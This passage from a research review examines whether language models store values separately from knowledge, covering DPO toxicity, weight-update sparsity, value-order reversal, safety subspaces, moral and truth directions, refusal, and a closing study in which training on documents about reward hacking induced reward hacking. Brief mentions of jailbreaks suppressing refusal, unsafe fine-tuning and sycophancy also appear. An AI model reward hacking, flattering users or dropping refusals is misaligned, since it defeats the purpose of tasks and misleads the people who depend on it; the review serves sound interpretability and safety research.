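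Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on about 560,000 online comments and selected the 128 fixed vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of them promoted insults and swear words. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score was 0.45. Subtracting one of these vectors near the end of the network lowered it to 0.31, and DPO lowered it to 0.21.

DPO left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. Across the whole model, the parameters before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99. Small adjustments in many layers together shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the patterns that switch the toxic vectors on. The model kept what it had learned about insults but learned to avoid using it.

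*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) repeated the analysis on four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that dampening a few toxic neurons can't fully explain the drop in toxicity. The original result is still a useful example of behaviour changing while the related knowledge stays. It supports separability under intervention much better than separability in location, because the change that produced the new behaviour was spread over many layers.

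### Few changed weights, or many small changes?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted how many weights training had changed. They examined published models trained with seven methods they count as reinforcement learning, including PPO and DPO. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% in models trained to imitate example answers. The researchers also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were nearly identical to those from the first runs and scored slightly higher on average.

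The changed weights were spread across the network rather than concentrated in a compartment for preferences, with nearly every weight matrix in every layer having a similar share of them. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can act along, and the matrices of changes had over 99% of the highest possible rank. So although only a small fraction of the weights changed, the changes could affect almost any direction in the activations.

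The sparsity also depended more on the training text than on whether the model was being trained on preferences. DPO changed more than 92% of the weights when it used responses unlike those the model would have written. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers changed 9%.

Some of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run models with weights in bfloat16, a format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change it can represent is about 0.00008. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so the stored weight would change only after some 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, yet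 about 99% showed no change after rounding. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity disappeared when training used a more precise format.

Rounding doesn't explain why some weights change visibly and others don't. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and found 36–92% of weights unchanged, even with a count that allows for the number format's precision. They then compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In one layer they examined closely, for any two models, about 58% of the weights that changed in either model changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance.

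The changes tended to fall outside the directions along which the original weight matrices act most strongly, while imitation training made its changes along those directions. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the network's internal coordinates without changing its outputs, the extra overlap vanished. They conclude that the structure left by pretraining guides where later training changes the weights.

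*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changes from reinforcement learning fall in the middle layers, which is closer to Chaudhury's result than to the even spread Mukherjee and colleagues found. It also reports that separate reinforcement learning runs don't converge on shared principal directions, unlike imitation training runs. This may be consistent with the overlap Zhu and colleagues measured, because two runs can change the same weights by different amounts and in opposite directions.

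The order of training matters because what a model learns first affects where it stores what it learns next. But those five models had learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, and their changes were still in many of the same places. A change in a weight is therefore weak evidence that the weight stores a value.

### Reversing an order of values

An engineer might be able to extract a preference from the weights and reverse it, even if preferences have no separate location in the network. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, tried this with 12,000 dilemmas, each a conflict between two of three values: honesty, justice and autonomy. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework.

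The researchers trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to favour one value over another, such as honesty over justice. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives a task vector, which is the change training made to each weight. Subtracting this vector from the original model, instead of adding it, should in principle produce a model that favours justice over honesty. It produced gibberish because training had also taught the models to answer in the required format, and the subtraction reversed that as well.

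To separate the two lessons, Agarwal and Choudhury took another pair of values and trained one model on each order, justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice. Averaging the two task vectors roughly cancels the opposite preferences and leaves what both models learned about answering, v_format. The researchers removed the part of the honesty vector that lay along v_format, which left v_preference, and built a new model from the original weights θ₀:

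θ_new = θ₀ + γ₁ × v_format − γ₂ × v_preference

The researchers chose the strengths γ₁ and γ₂ by trying many values on a separate set of dilemmas. The new 3-billion-weight models usually reached at least 97% of the accuracy of models trained directly on the reversed order, though the figure was 85% for one pair in Hindi. The smaller models reached at least 80%.

Combining preferences didn't work. A model that ranks honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should also rank honesty above autonomy, but models built by combining the first two vectors answered the third kind of dilemma almost at random. Suppose each value had a direction of its own, h for honesty, j for justice and a for autonomy, all perpendicular and equally long. If a preference were the difference between two of these, adding two preferences would give the third:

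(h − j) + (j − a) = h − a

The vectors h − j and j − a would then be 120 degrees apart. Agarwal and Choudhury report angles above 80 degrees, which they describe as nearly perpendicular. The models seem to have learned a separate rule for each pair instead of one ranking of all three values. Noise might also explain the angles, because unrelated vectors with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

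This is some of the better evidence for separability under intervention, although the preferences were artificial and the models were small. The researchers tested the edited models only on dilemmas, so it's unclear whether reversing a preference affected what the models knew. The method also required training two models with opposite preferences to work out which part of the change to leave alone.

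### Directions that help with any kind of learning

If preference training changes a model's weights along directions specific to values, then other training should mostly change them along different directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this for safety in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its assistant version to get the alignment update. They then used singular value decomposition to split this update into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. Earlier work had treated the top-ranked directions as the ones that encode safety.

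The researchers then trained copies of the assistant further, some on mathematics problems and some on unsafe answers. They projected each new change onto the leading directions of the alignment update, keeping only the part along those directions. For example, if a change is (3, 4) and the leading direction is (1, 0), the projection keeps (3, 0), which has 9/25, or 36%, of the original squared length.

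Any set of directions will keep some of a change, so the test needs controls. One control used the same number of directions, picked at random from the alignment update regardless of rank. The other used that number of directions from a matrix of random numbers. All three sets kept about the same share of the change's squared length, whether the model had been learning mathematics or unsafe answers. The change from unsafe training therefore wasn't concentrated in the supposed safety directions.

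Changes projected onto the leading directions improved mathematics more than changes projected onto the controls, and they also made unsafe training more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model is most sensitive to training of any kind along these directions. They also trained models on a mixture of mathematics and unsafe examples. The table shows results for the three Qwen models when the projection used half of the directions. The harm score is another model's rating of the answers, from 1 to 5.

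| Part of the change kept | 1.5B: maths, harm | 3B: maths, harm | 7B: maths, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47%, 1.55 | 61%, 1.47 | 74%, 1.30 |
| Leading directions | 55%, 1.80 | 65%, 1.69 | 75%, 1.60 |
| Random choice from the update | 53%, 1.63 | 64%, 1.62 | 76%, 1.46 |
| Directions from a random matrix | 52%, 1.68 | 64%, 1.57 | 75%, 1.48 |
| All | 60%, 2.16 | 73%, 1.99 | 81%, 1.96 |

The differences between the leading directions and the controls are small, and in the 7B model they appear only in the harm score. "Alike" is therefore slightly too strong for the mixed data. But the numbers don't support the idea that the leading directions protect the model, since the harm score was highest along those directions.

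Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the opposite projection, which discards the leading directions and keeps the rest. If those directions carried the harmful part of the mixed training, removing them should have reduced harm and spared mathematical performance. Removing them hurt mathematical performance more than removing random directions did, and reduced harm at about the same rate.

The researchers found no evidence that safety has its own directions elsewhere in the weights. They compared the main directions of different updates, using a score that is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. Alignment and unsafe training change safety in opposite ways, so any safety directions should appear in both updates. But the largest overlap was between mathematics and unsafe training. Even more surprisingly, in models the researchers had trained only on safe answers, safety training overlapped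 most with mathematics. Repeating the tests on a model trained for safety with DPO alone led to the same conclusions, and no single layer separated safety from other learning.

### How both results can be true

Suppose that a single weight in a pretrained network controls how fully it answers requests. Preference training raises this weight from 1 to 1.5 because raters like complete answers. The change is small and local by any of the measures above, but the model now gives fuller answers about algebra, gardening and everything else. Later training that changes this weight will also have a large effect, whatever subject it covers. An engineer could therefore find the weight that preference training changed without finding a place where the model stores its preferences.

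Real changes involve many more weights than the example does, but it shows why Chaudhury's findings and those of Ponkshe and colleagues needn't conflict. Patching and weight counts measure how large and how concentrated a change is, while the projections test whether the directions of that change are also used for anything else.

The results on refusal need a different explanation, because Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce largely overlapping activations. Sometimes the activations for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped less with each other than with those for harmless prompts. This doesn't necessarily rule out the refusal directions that Du and colleagues used, because a measure of overlap between large sets of directions can show that most are shared but easily miss a single exception. If the activations for harmful prompts vary along 100 directions,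 and those for harmless prompts share 99 of them, the overlap score is 0.99, but the one remaining direction could still be enough to control refusal.

The evidence against a separate safety region is fairly strong for the main directions of change in models of up to 7 billion weights. It is much weaker against a thin signal that the rest of the network might use to produce its choices, such as the evaluative direction that Gilg and colleagues found.

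### Alignment as a short program

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after turning a base model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. They argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to users. Critics, including Lambert, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples. Part of the disagreement was about words, since nobody had defined "superficial".

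Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of a computer program. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can also use a model with weights θ. The hypothesis is then that, for many tasks, C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch has to handle English, planning and arithmetic, but one that can use a pretrained model may need only a few hints.

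No method can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. These contained compressed prompts, training examples, or extra weights. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

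A pretrained model could need a far longer program to reach its best score. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its highest score in mathematics, and another model needed about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1 kilobyte made little difference. Developers had included training data for the mathematics test in post-training, which may account for some of this. Still, the result gives "superficial" a measurable meaning, because it shows that post-training lets a short program reach abilities that previously required a long one.

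The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the study didn't measure how many bits a value takes. A similar result may hold for values, since reward models keep biases from the base models they started from. Wentworth's argument about pointing to stored concepts also predicts a short program.

But a change with a short description can still be spread across the whole network, so its shortness doesn't imply a separate store. For example, "multiply every weight by 1.01" is a very short program that changes the entire network. Many of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues built hold a few examples and train the model on them, which spreads the effect of a small file over a great many weights. The length also depends on how one describes the change. The researchers' largest set of training examples takes about 30 million bits. Earlier work had compressed the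 weight changes from such training to about one bit per weight, which would be 3 billion bits for the smallest model in the study, a hundred times as many.

A prompt such as "answer as a miser would" is only a few words long, and anyone who can see it can restore the old behaviour by deleting it. If developers instead train the model on a miser's answers until it gives them unprompted, the change may be just as simple to describe, but it is stored in the model's weights and can't be removed by deleting text.

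## Do models encode what is good and what is true in the same way?

Values don't seem to occupy a separate region of the weights, but a model could still encode them along directions that are independent of facts. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found from Gemma's choices between tasks is evidence against this, because it also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations. Researchers who looked specifically for shared directions have found that models judge many kinds of good in much the same way, and that base models already do so. It is harder to tell whether models judge truth in that way too, or whether the shared direction encodes their readiness to agree.

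### An axis drawn from opinions

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values, such as one in favour of legal abortion. The model either chose between supporting and opposing each statement or rated its support from 0 to 9. For 134 statements that the model supported about half the time, the researchers took the activations at the last token before the answer and found their first principal component, the axis along which they varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this component accounted for 26.3% of the variation. A statement's position on it correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice, while no other component correlated above 0.3.

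Steering along the axis also changed judgments unrelated to policy. It shifted whether the model judged news headlines to be positive or negative. When the model had to pick one of two words, steering shifted its choice between "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

Lu and colleagues then asked 100 questions about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", and derived a truth axis from the activations in the same way. They measured each activation along both axes, and the two sets of measurements correlated at 0.995. They called the shared direction the valence-assent axis because it seemed to encode both how good something is (valence) and whether the model accepts a claim (assent).

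Steering along the axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When the model had to reason before judging whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, steering led it to write that "i" comes before "h" and conclude that the false claim was right. On a question about toads and frogs, it focused on the differences between the animals when steered towards "no" and on how biologists classify them when steered towards "yes". The more strongly the researchers steered the model towards the wrong answer, the more often it argued coherently from false premises.

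The model also evaluated 30 contested statements, including conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Its reasoning was sound in 66.7% of cases when it was pushed hardest towards opposing them, but in only 36.7% when it was pushed hardest towards supporting them. Some of that difference probably comes from the statements, since sound arguments for pseudoscience are hard to find.

### What a correlation of 0.995 measures

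The figure of 0.995 compares readings along the two axes. The axes themselves correlated at 0.640, which puts them about 50 degrees apart.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how both figures can be correct. The directions for "good" and "true" were g = (1, 0) and t = (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6. Suppose that true statements about the alphabet all have the activation t and false ones −t. The readings are then 1 and −1 along t, and 0.6 and −0.6 along g, so the two sets correlate perfectly. They would still correlate perfectly if the overlap were only 0.1. The readings correlated at 0.88 in the original four cases, where goodness and truth varied independently. Alphabetical order is neither good nor bad, so Lu and colleagues' questions can't show whether the two axes give different readings when a claim is true but unwelcome.

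An overlap of 0.640 is still very large. It is close to the highest we could expect, because the axes from the two versions of the opinion task, choosing and rating, correlated at only 0.761. Changing the answer format therefore moved the axis nearly as far as switching from opinions to the alphabet.

Lu and colleagues repeated the work on seven more assistants from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion weights. The overlap between the opinion and truth axes ranged from 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B. Steering against the truth produced more coherent false arguments in every model, and larger models were no more resistant. The researchers suspect that the axis emerges in pretraining but didn't test any base models.

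### One circuit for many kinds of good

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did test base models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They studied seven, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and the assistant version of each. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a few words, and five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked them. Of the 227 pairs that passed, 80 were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Another 107 involved other norms (prudence, etiquette, taste or good reasoning), such as verifying a surprising statistic before citing it or just trusting it. The other 40 were descriptive, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

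The models completed prompts such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers scored each completion by the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "right", minus that of 14 negative ones. They then looked for the attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) behind the difference between the two versions of a pair. To measure each head's effect, they copied its output from the better version into the worse one.

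Almost every head had a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on the original descriptive controls, so Liga and colleagues compared shares:

share of head h = size of its effect ÷ sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

Suppose four heads have effects of 4, 2, 1 and 1 on one pair, and 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on another. Every head has twice the effect on the first pair, so the first head's share of the total effect is 50% for both pairs.

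The researchers had used a separate set of pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to moral judgments. On the new pairs, these heads had the same share of the effect for moral judgments as for judgments by other norms (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90.

These heads also contributed to the models' preference for the better version. In the median model, replacing the heads' output with its average removed 23% of that preference on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. On everyday scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, the same change removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

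The heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect when a pair involved a norm than when it described a thing. To find out why, the researchers wrote 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. These pairs don't judge anyone's conduct, yet without the word "morally" the heads' share was the same as for pairs involving norms. The circuit therefore seems to be used for evaluation in general, though it contributes somewhat more when phrases are about people.

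A single direction could also shift all of these judgments. The researchers computed this direction by averaging the difference in activations between the better and worse versions of the non-moral normative pairs. In all 14 models, adding it to the activations about three quarters of the way through the network made verdicts on both versions more favourable, for moral, other normative and descriptive pairs.

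### Knowing which standard applies

The models could still identify which kind of good was meant. Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples and had them complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". The models' top choice among the five standards matched the annotators' 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The information was also present when the prompt didn't call for it. Removing the direction associated with moral words, or replacing it with another standard's direction, weakened moral verdicts by 2–11% in seven of the eight models with up to 3 billion weights, and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

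This information might only reflect subject matter, since moral phrases mention theft and cruelty more often. So the researchers also wrote pairs of phrases that differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving one's own unfastened is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the main set identified the moral phrase in 90% of these pairs. The models encode the difference between morality and prudence, but mostly use the same mechanisms to evaluate both.

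This arrangement comes from pretraining. The effect of moral pairs was divided among the heads in a similar way in the base and assistant versions, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 in six of the seven models and 0.78 in the seventh. Learning about the world first did not give these models a separate system for moral judgment that preference training could later adjust in isolation.

The study also affects how to read earlier searches for moral features. When Liga and colleagues looked for dictionary features that distinguish moral from neutral prompts, most of what they found responded to the word "morally". A phrase about the harvest that ended in "morally" activated these features almost as strongly as a moral phrase did. Reblitz-Richardson avoided this problem by using full sentences without that kind of cue word, but the overlap among those six moral directions could still reflect evaluation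 in general.

None of the 227 pairs contrasts a true statement with a false one. The descriptive pairs are about how good a thing is, and the reasoning pairs are about whether someone is being careful. The results are strong evidence that base models encode different kinds of good together, but they don't show that truth is one of those kinds.

### When morality changes a price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep morality separate from facts such as an object's price. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, and added objects of different prices to the background. They also rewrote each action with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, and the researchers chose the objects so that price and morality were unrelated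 too.

The models mostly rated morality as people did, regardless of grammar or price, but their grammar and price ratings were less independent of morality. For each model, the table shows how these ratings correlate with the correct standard and with human ratings of how moral the action was.

| Model | Grammar: correct standard | Grammar: morality | Price: correct standard | Price: morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
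| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings followed the morality of the scene much more closely than the price. By contrast, Qwen3 32B kept grammar almost completely separate from morality, and Gemma 3 kept price fairly separate from it. A model can evidently learn to keep these judgments apart, but it may separate one pair and not another, as GPT-5.4 nano did.

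Cho and colleagues found similar overlaps in the activations of both the base and assistant versions of three models. They suggest that the overlap comes partly from pretraining, because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike. Byrnes's account would predict this, since in it models keep things apart only as far as people do in writing. But in Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and economic readings was 0.37 at an early layer and −0.80 at a middle one, so the overlap isn't a single fixed direction.

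The researchers then intervened on the moral direction while models rated prices. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's ratings and the real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings improved too. Judgments of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change. So the moral information had been interfering with the price and grammar ratings. But the ratings improved when the researchers reversed the moral part of the activation, while removing it had no reliable effect. If the moral direction alone had caused the errors, reversing it should have made objects in cruel scenes seem expensive, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

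### Expecting to succeed

In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward a system can expect from its current position. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like this in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns from feedback whether it has succeeded. Once the assistant had worked out the rule, they compared its activations before and after the point in a paragraph where it met the rule, and used the difference as the value axis.

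This direction tracks how well the model seems to be doing. On competition mathematics, its readings were higher when the model called its answer correct, and steering towards low value made the model stop and reconsider more often. Correct code also scored higher on average than the same code with errors. An expectation of success is closer to a belief than to a preference, since someone can expect to succeed at a task they dislike.

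Preference training nevertheless changed the readings. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. Before training, the chosen word had the highest reading among the options 21% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards it did so 36.2% of the time, although nothing in the training referred to confidence. When told to use their preferred word in function and variable names in unrelated code, the models acted more confident, writing fewer comments, just as they did when steered towards high value.

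The value axis doesn't seem to make the model choose the word. The models' rate of picking it rose from 27% to 88%, far more than the readings did, and when the researchers steered the word in the user's list along this axis, the original model didn't pick it more often. They built a second axis by comparing the first successful paragraph with the next one, written after the user's approval, and steering along it raised the selection rate slightly, from 37.7% to 44.1%. They suggest that the second axis encodes how good something is and the first encodes how confident the assistant is. If so, the model encodes goodness and expected success along different directions, and training on a preference affects both.

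Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, found a broader direction by training models in a maze of emoji chosen for their lack of emotional associations. They rewarded moves that led to a ruler and punished moves that led to a card index. The direction that distinguished the two kinds of move also separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Readings along it were higher for correct answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions than for incorrect ones, even when the model was equally confident in both. The effects remained when the emoji were swapped, so they didn't depend on the pictures.

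The direction also worked in models that had never seen the maze, and Han and colleagues trace it back to models that had only been pretrained. This is the most direct evidence that a base model links something like goodness to correctness, and that training on reward later uses that link. But a correct answer is also a success, so the direction could track how well things are going rather than truth itself.

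### Goodness, truth or agreement?

A model that is about to answer "right", "support" or "yes" has to represent that answer somewhere, so an axis found at the last token might encode only the coming answer, or the model's agreement with a claim, rather than goodness or truth. These usually go together, but questions about unwelcome truths and comforting falsehoods can separate them. The table shows whether a reading along the axis should be high or low for each possibility.

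| Claim and question | Goodness | Truth | Coming "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smoking causes cancer." Is this true? | Low | High | High |
| "Smoking causes cancer." Is this false? | Low | High | Low |
| "Nobody dies of cancer." Is this true? | High | Low | Low |
| "Nobody dies of cancer." Is this false? | High | Low | High |

Lu and colleagues didn't cross the three in this way, but they checked whether readings along their axis predicted the truth about the alphabet or the model's own answers. A score of 1 means the readings separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance.

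| Model | Correct answers | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 90% | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

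In most of these models, the axis clearly encodes the model's answer more than the truth. Gemma-2 9B did no better than guessing, yet the readings predicted its answers perfectly. In the largest model, however, the readings separated true from false almost perfectly even though the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly. The axis must therefore encode more than the model's answers in that case, but a single test of 100 questions is weak evidence for a trend with model size.

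The same objection applies even to ordinary truth probes. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a truth probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers in a conversation and then left unchanged. After the user replied, the probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies a likely reason. If a probe's training examples include only truthful answers, the correct answer always matches what the model is about to output, so the probe may learn to detect either one. In a game where the model sometimes lied, probes trained this way identified the correct answer in middle layers, but their readings reversed in later layers, so a probe used only on those later layers would have missed it.

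The shared direction encodes more than the word "yes". When Jiang and colleagues asked whether an answer was incorrect instead of correct, steering had the opposite effect on "yes" answers, as expected if the axis encodes confidence. Lu and colleagues' steering worked across several sets of answers, including letters and numbers, and calling a headline positive doesn't involve agreeing with it. Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads they studied mattered even when a prompt consisted only of the phrase and "is", with no question to agree with.

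But those prompts still measured evaluative words. Liga and colleagues also had the models choose between the two versions as "Option A" and "Option B". In only 6 or 7 of the 14 models, removing the heads weakened the choice more than removing any of the random sets did. The circuit may therefore be more important for calling something good than for choosing it. This matters because a model's own preferences should show up in its choices, whether or not it gives a verdict.

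In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found different directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise of the user. They could strengthen or weaken each one without affecting the others, which is hard to reconcile with models having only one axis for agreement.

Lu and colleagues' axis may be best described as a favourable verdict, which can mean "right", "support" or "positive" depending on the question. Cake judges and accountants could both score out of ten without sharing any knowledge about cakes or accounts. Similarly, a model could use one scale for its verdicts and still keep its knowledge of what is good separate from its knowledge of what is true. A shared scale would still make steering risky, because raising the score for one kind of question also raises it for the others.

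### Recognising harm without refusing

Refusal offers a cleaner test, because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied requests where harmfulness and refusal did not match. At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it accepted resembled those of other harmful requests. A few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they resembled those of other accepted requests. The model seemed to encode harmfulness first and whether to refuse afterwards.

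Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request, which would normally be refused, now called for an affirmative answer. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

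The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects what the model judges to be harmful. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves that judgment unchanged. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may mainly produce words of refusal. If so, it would favour "No" however the model judged the request, and the test couldn't show that the judgment had stayed the same.

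Other results still support separation. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Training models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to detect harmful requests that relied on persuasion. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful requests.

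A model's sense of what is harmful is part of its knowledge of values, while its tendency to refuse is one of its own dispositions. These results suggest that an assistant can encode the two separately, even if it judges many kinds of good on one scale. The experiments used only assistants, so they can't show whether the separation comes from pretraining or from learning to refuse.

### More than one direction for truth

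Models may also represent truth along more than one direction, which would limit how much of it any single direction could share with goodness. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that models represent truth in several dimensions. One direction separates true statements from false ones in general. Another does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France".

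Suppose a probe picks up both. Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let P be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The probe's reading might be

reading = T + 2 × T × P

A true affirmative statement then scores 3, but a true negated one scores −1, so the probe classifies it as false. Testing the probe only on affirmative statements would miss this error. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction that depends on negation dominates in early layers, where it accounts for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, compared with 0.1 for the general direction. The general direction dominates by the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general one become more consistent as models become more capable, so some of this complexity may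 be limited to weaker models.

Truth directions also vary between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of directions found from different tasks overlap by less than 0.5. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word, since an overlap of 0.4 would still be far above chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general and specialised truth directions. The general ones detect falsehood across many subjects, but the specialised ones steer the model better. The paper also reports that post-training makes sycophantic lies more distinct from other falsehoods. The stable truth direction that Du and colleagues found for simple statements may therefore not extend to all subjects or to sycophantic lies.

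A model also needs to represent what other people would accept as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes claims people in a given era believed from claims that were false even by the standards of the time. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to that of a truth probe trained on the base model. A model can then write a character who sincerely believes a false claim without itself treating the claim as true.

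So a model steered along the valence-assent axis could still represent what is true. In some answers, Lu and colleagues' steered models still stated the facts correctly before giving a conclusion that steering had reversed.

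## Does changing what a model believes change what it values, and the reverse?

Steering affects a model only while it runs, but training changes its weights permanently. Developers often retrain models to update facts or change preferences. If values and knowledge are separable under intervention, training aimed at one should not change the other. Ordinary preference training mostly leaves knowledge intact, judging by exam scores. But researchers have also found that training on small, harmless-looking datasets can change a model's values broadly, and that changing a model's values can alter what it treats as true.

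### The same wishes under a different forecast

An agent whose values stay the same will still act differently when its beliefs change. Suppose someone scores a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, getting soaked at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 6 whatever the weather, because carrying one is a nuisance.

| Choice | Expected score at 10% chance of rain | Expected score at 60% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
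| Leave the umbrella | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 |
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 |

At a 10% chance of rain they leave the umbrella at home, and at 60% they take it, although their preferences haven't changed. Now suppose they come to hate getting wet and score a soaking at −40. Leaving the umbrella at home at a 10% chance of rain is then worth 9 − 4 = 5, so they take it. A neighbour who sees them with the umbrella can't tell whether the forecast got worse or they came to dislike getting wet more.

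To tell them apart, the neighbour has to hold beliefs fixed, for example by checking that both versions of the person accept the same forecast of a 10% chance of rain. Only the one who hates getting wet still takes the umbrella. So if a model's choices change after training on facts, that counts against separability only if the model also wants something different. Hating rain more shouldn't make anyone think it more likely, so a change in values that shifts factual beliefs also counts against separability.

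### Reading about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tested whether training a model on descriptions of a behaviour could change how the model behaves. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one saying that Claude often hacks its rewards and the other that it never does. Neither set contained examples of hacking. They continued training several pretrained Anthropic models on one set or the other, then gave the models tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

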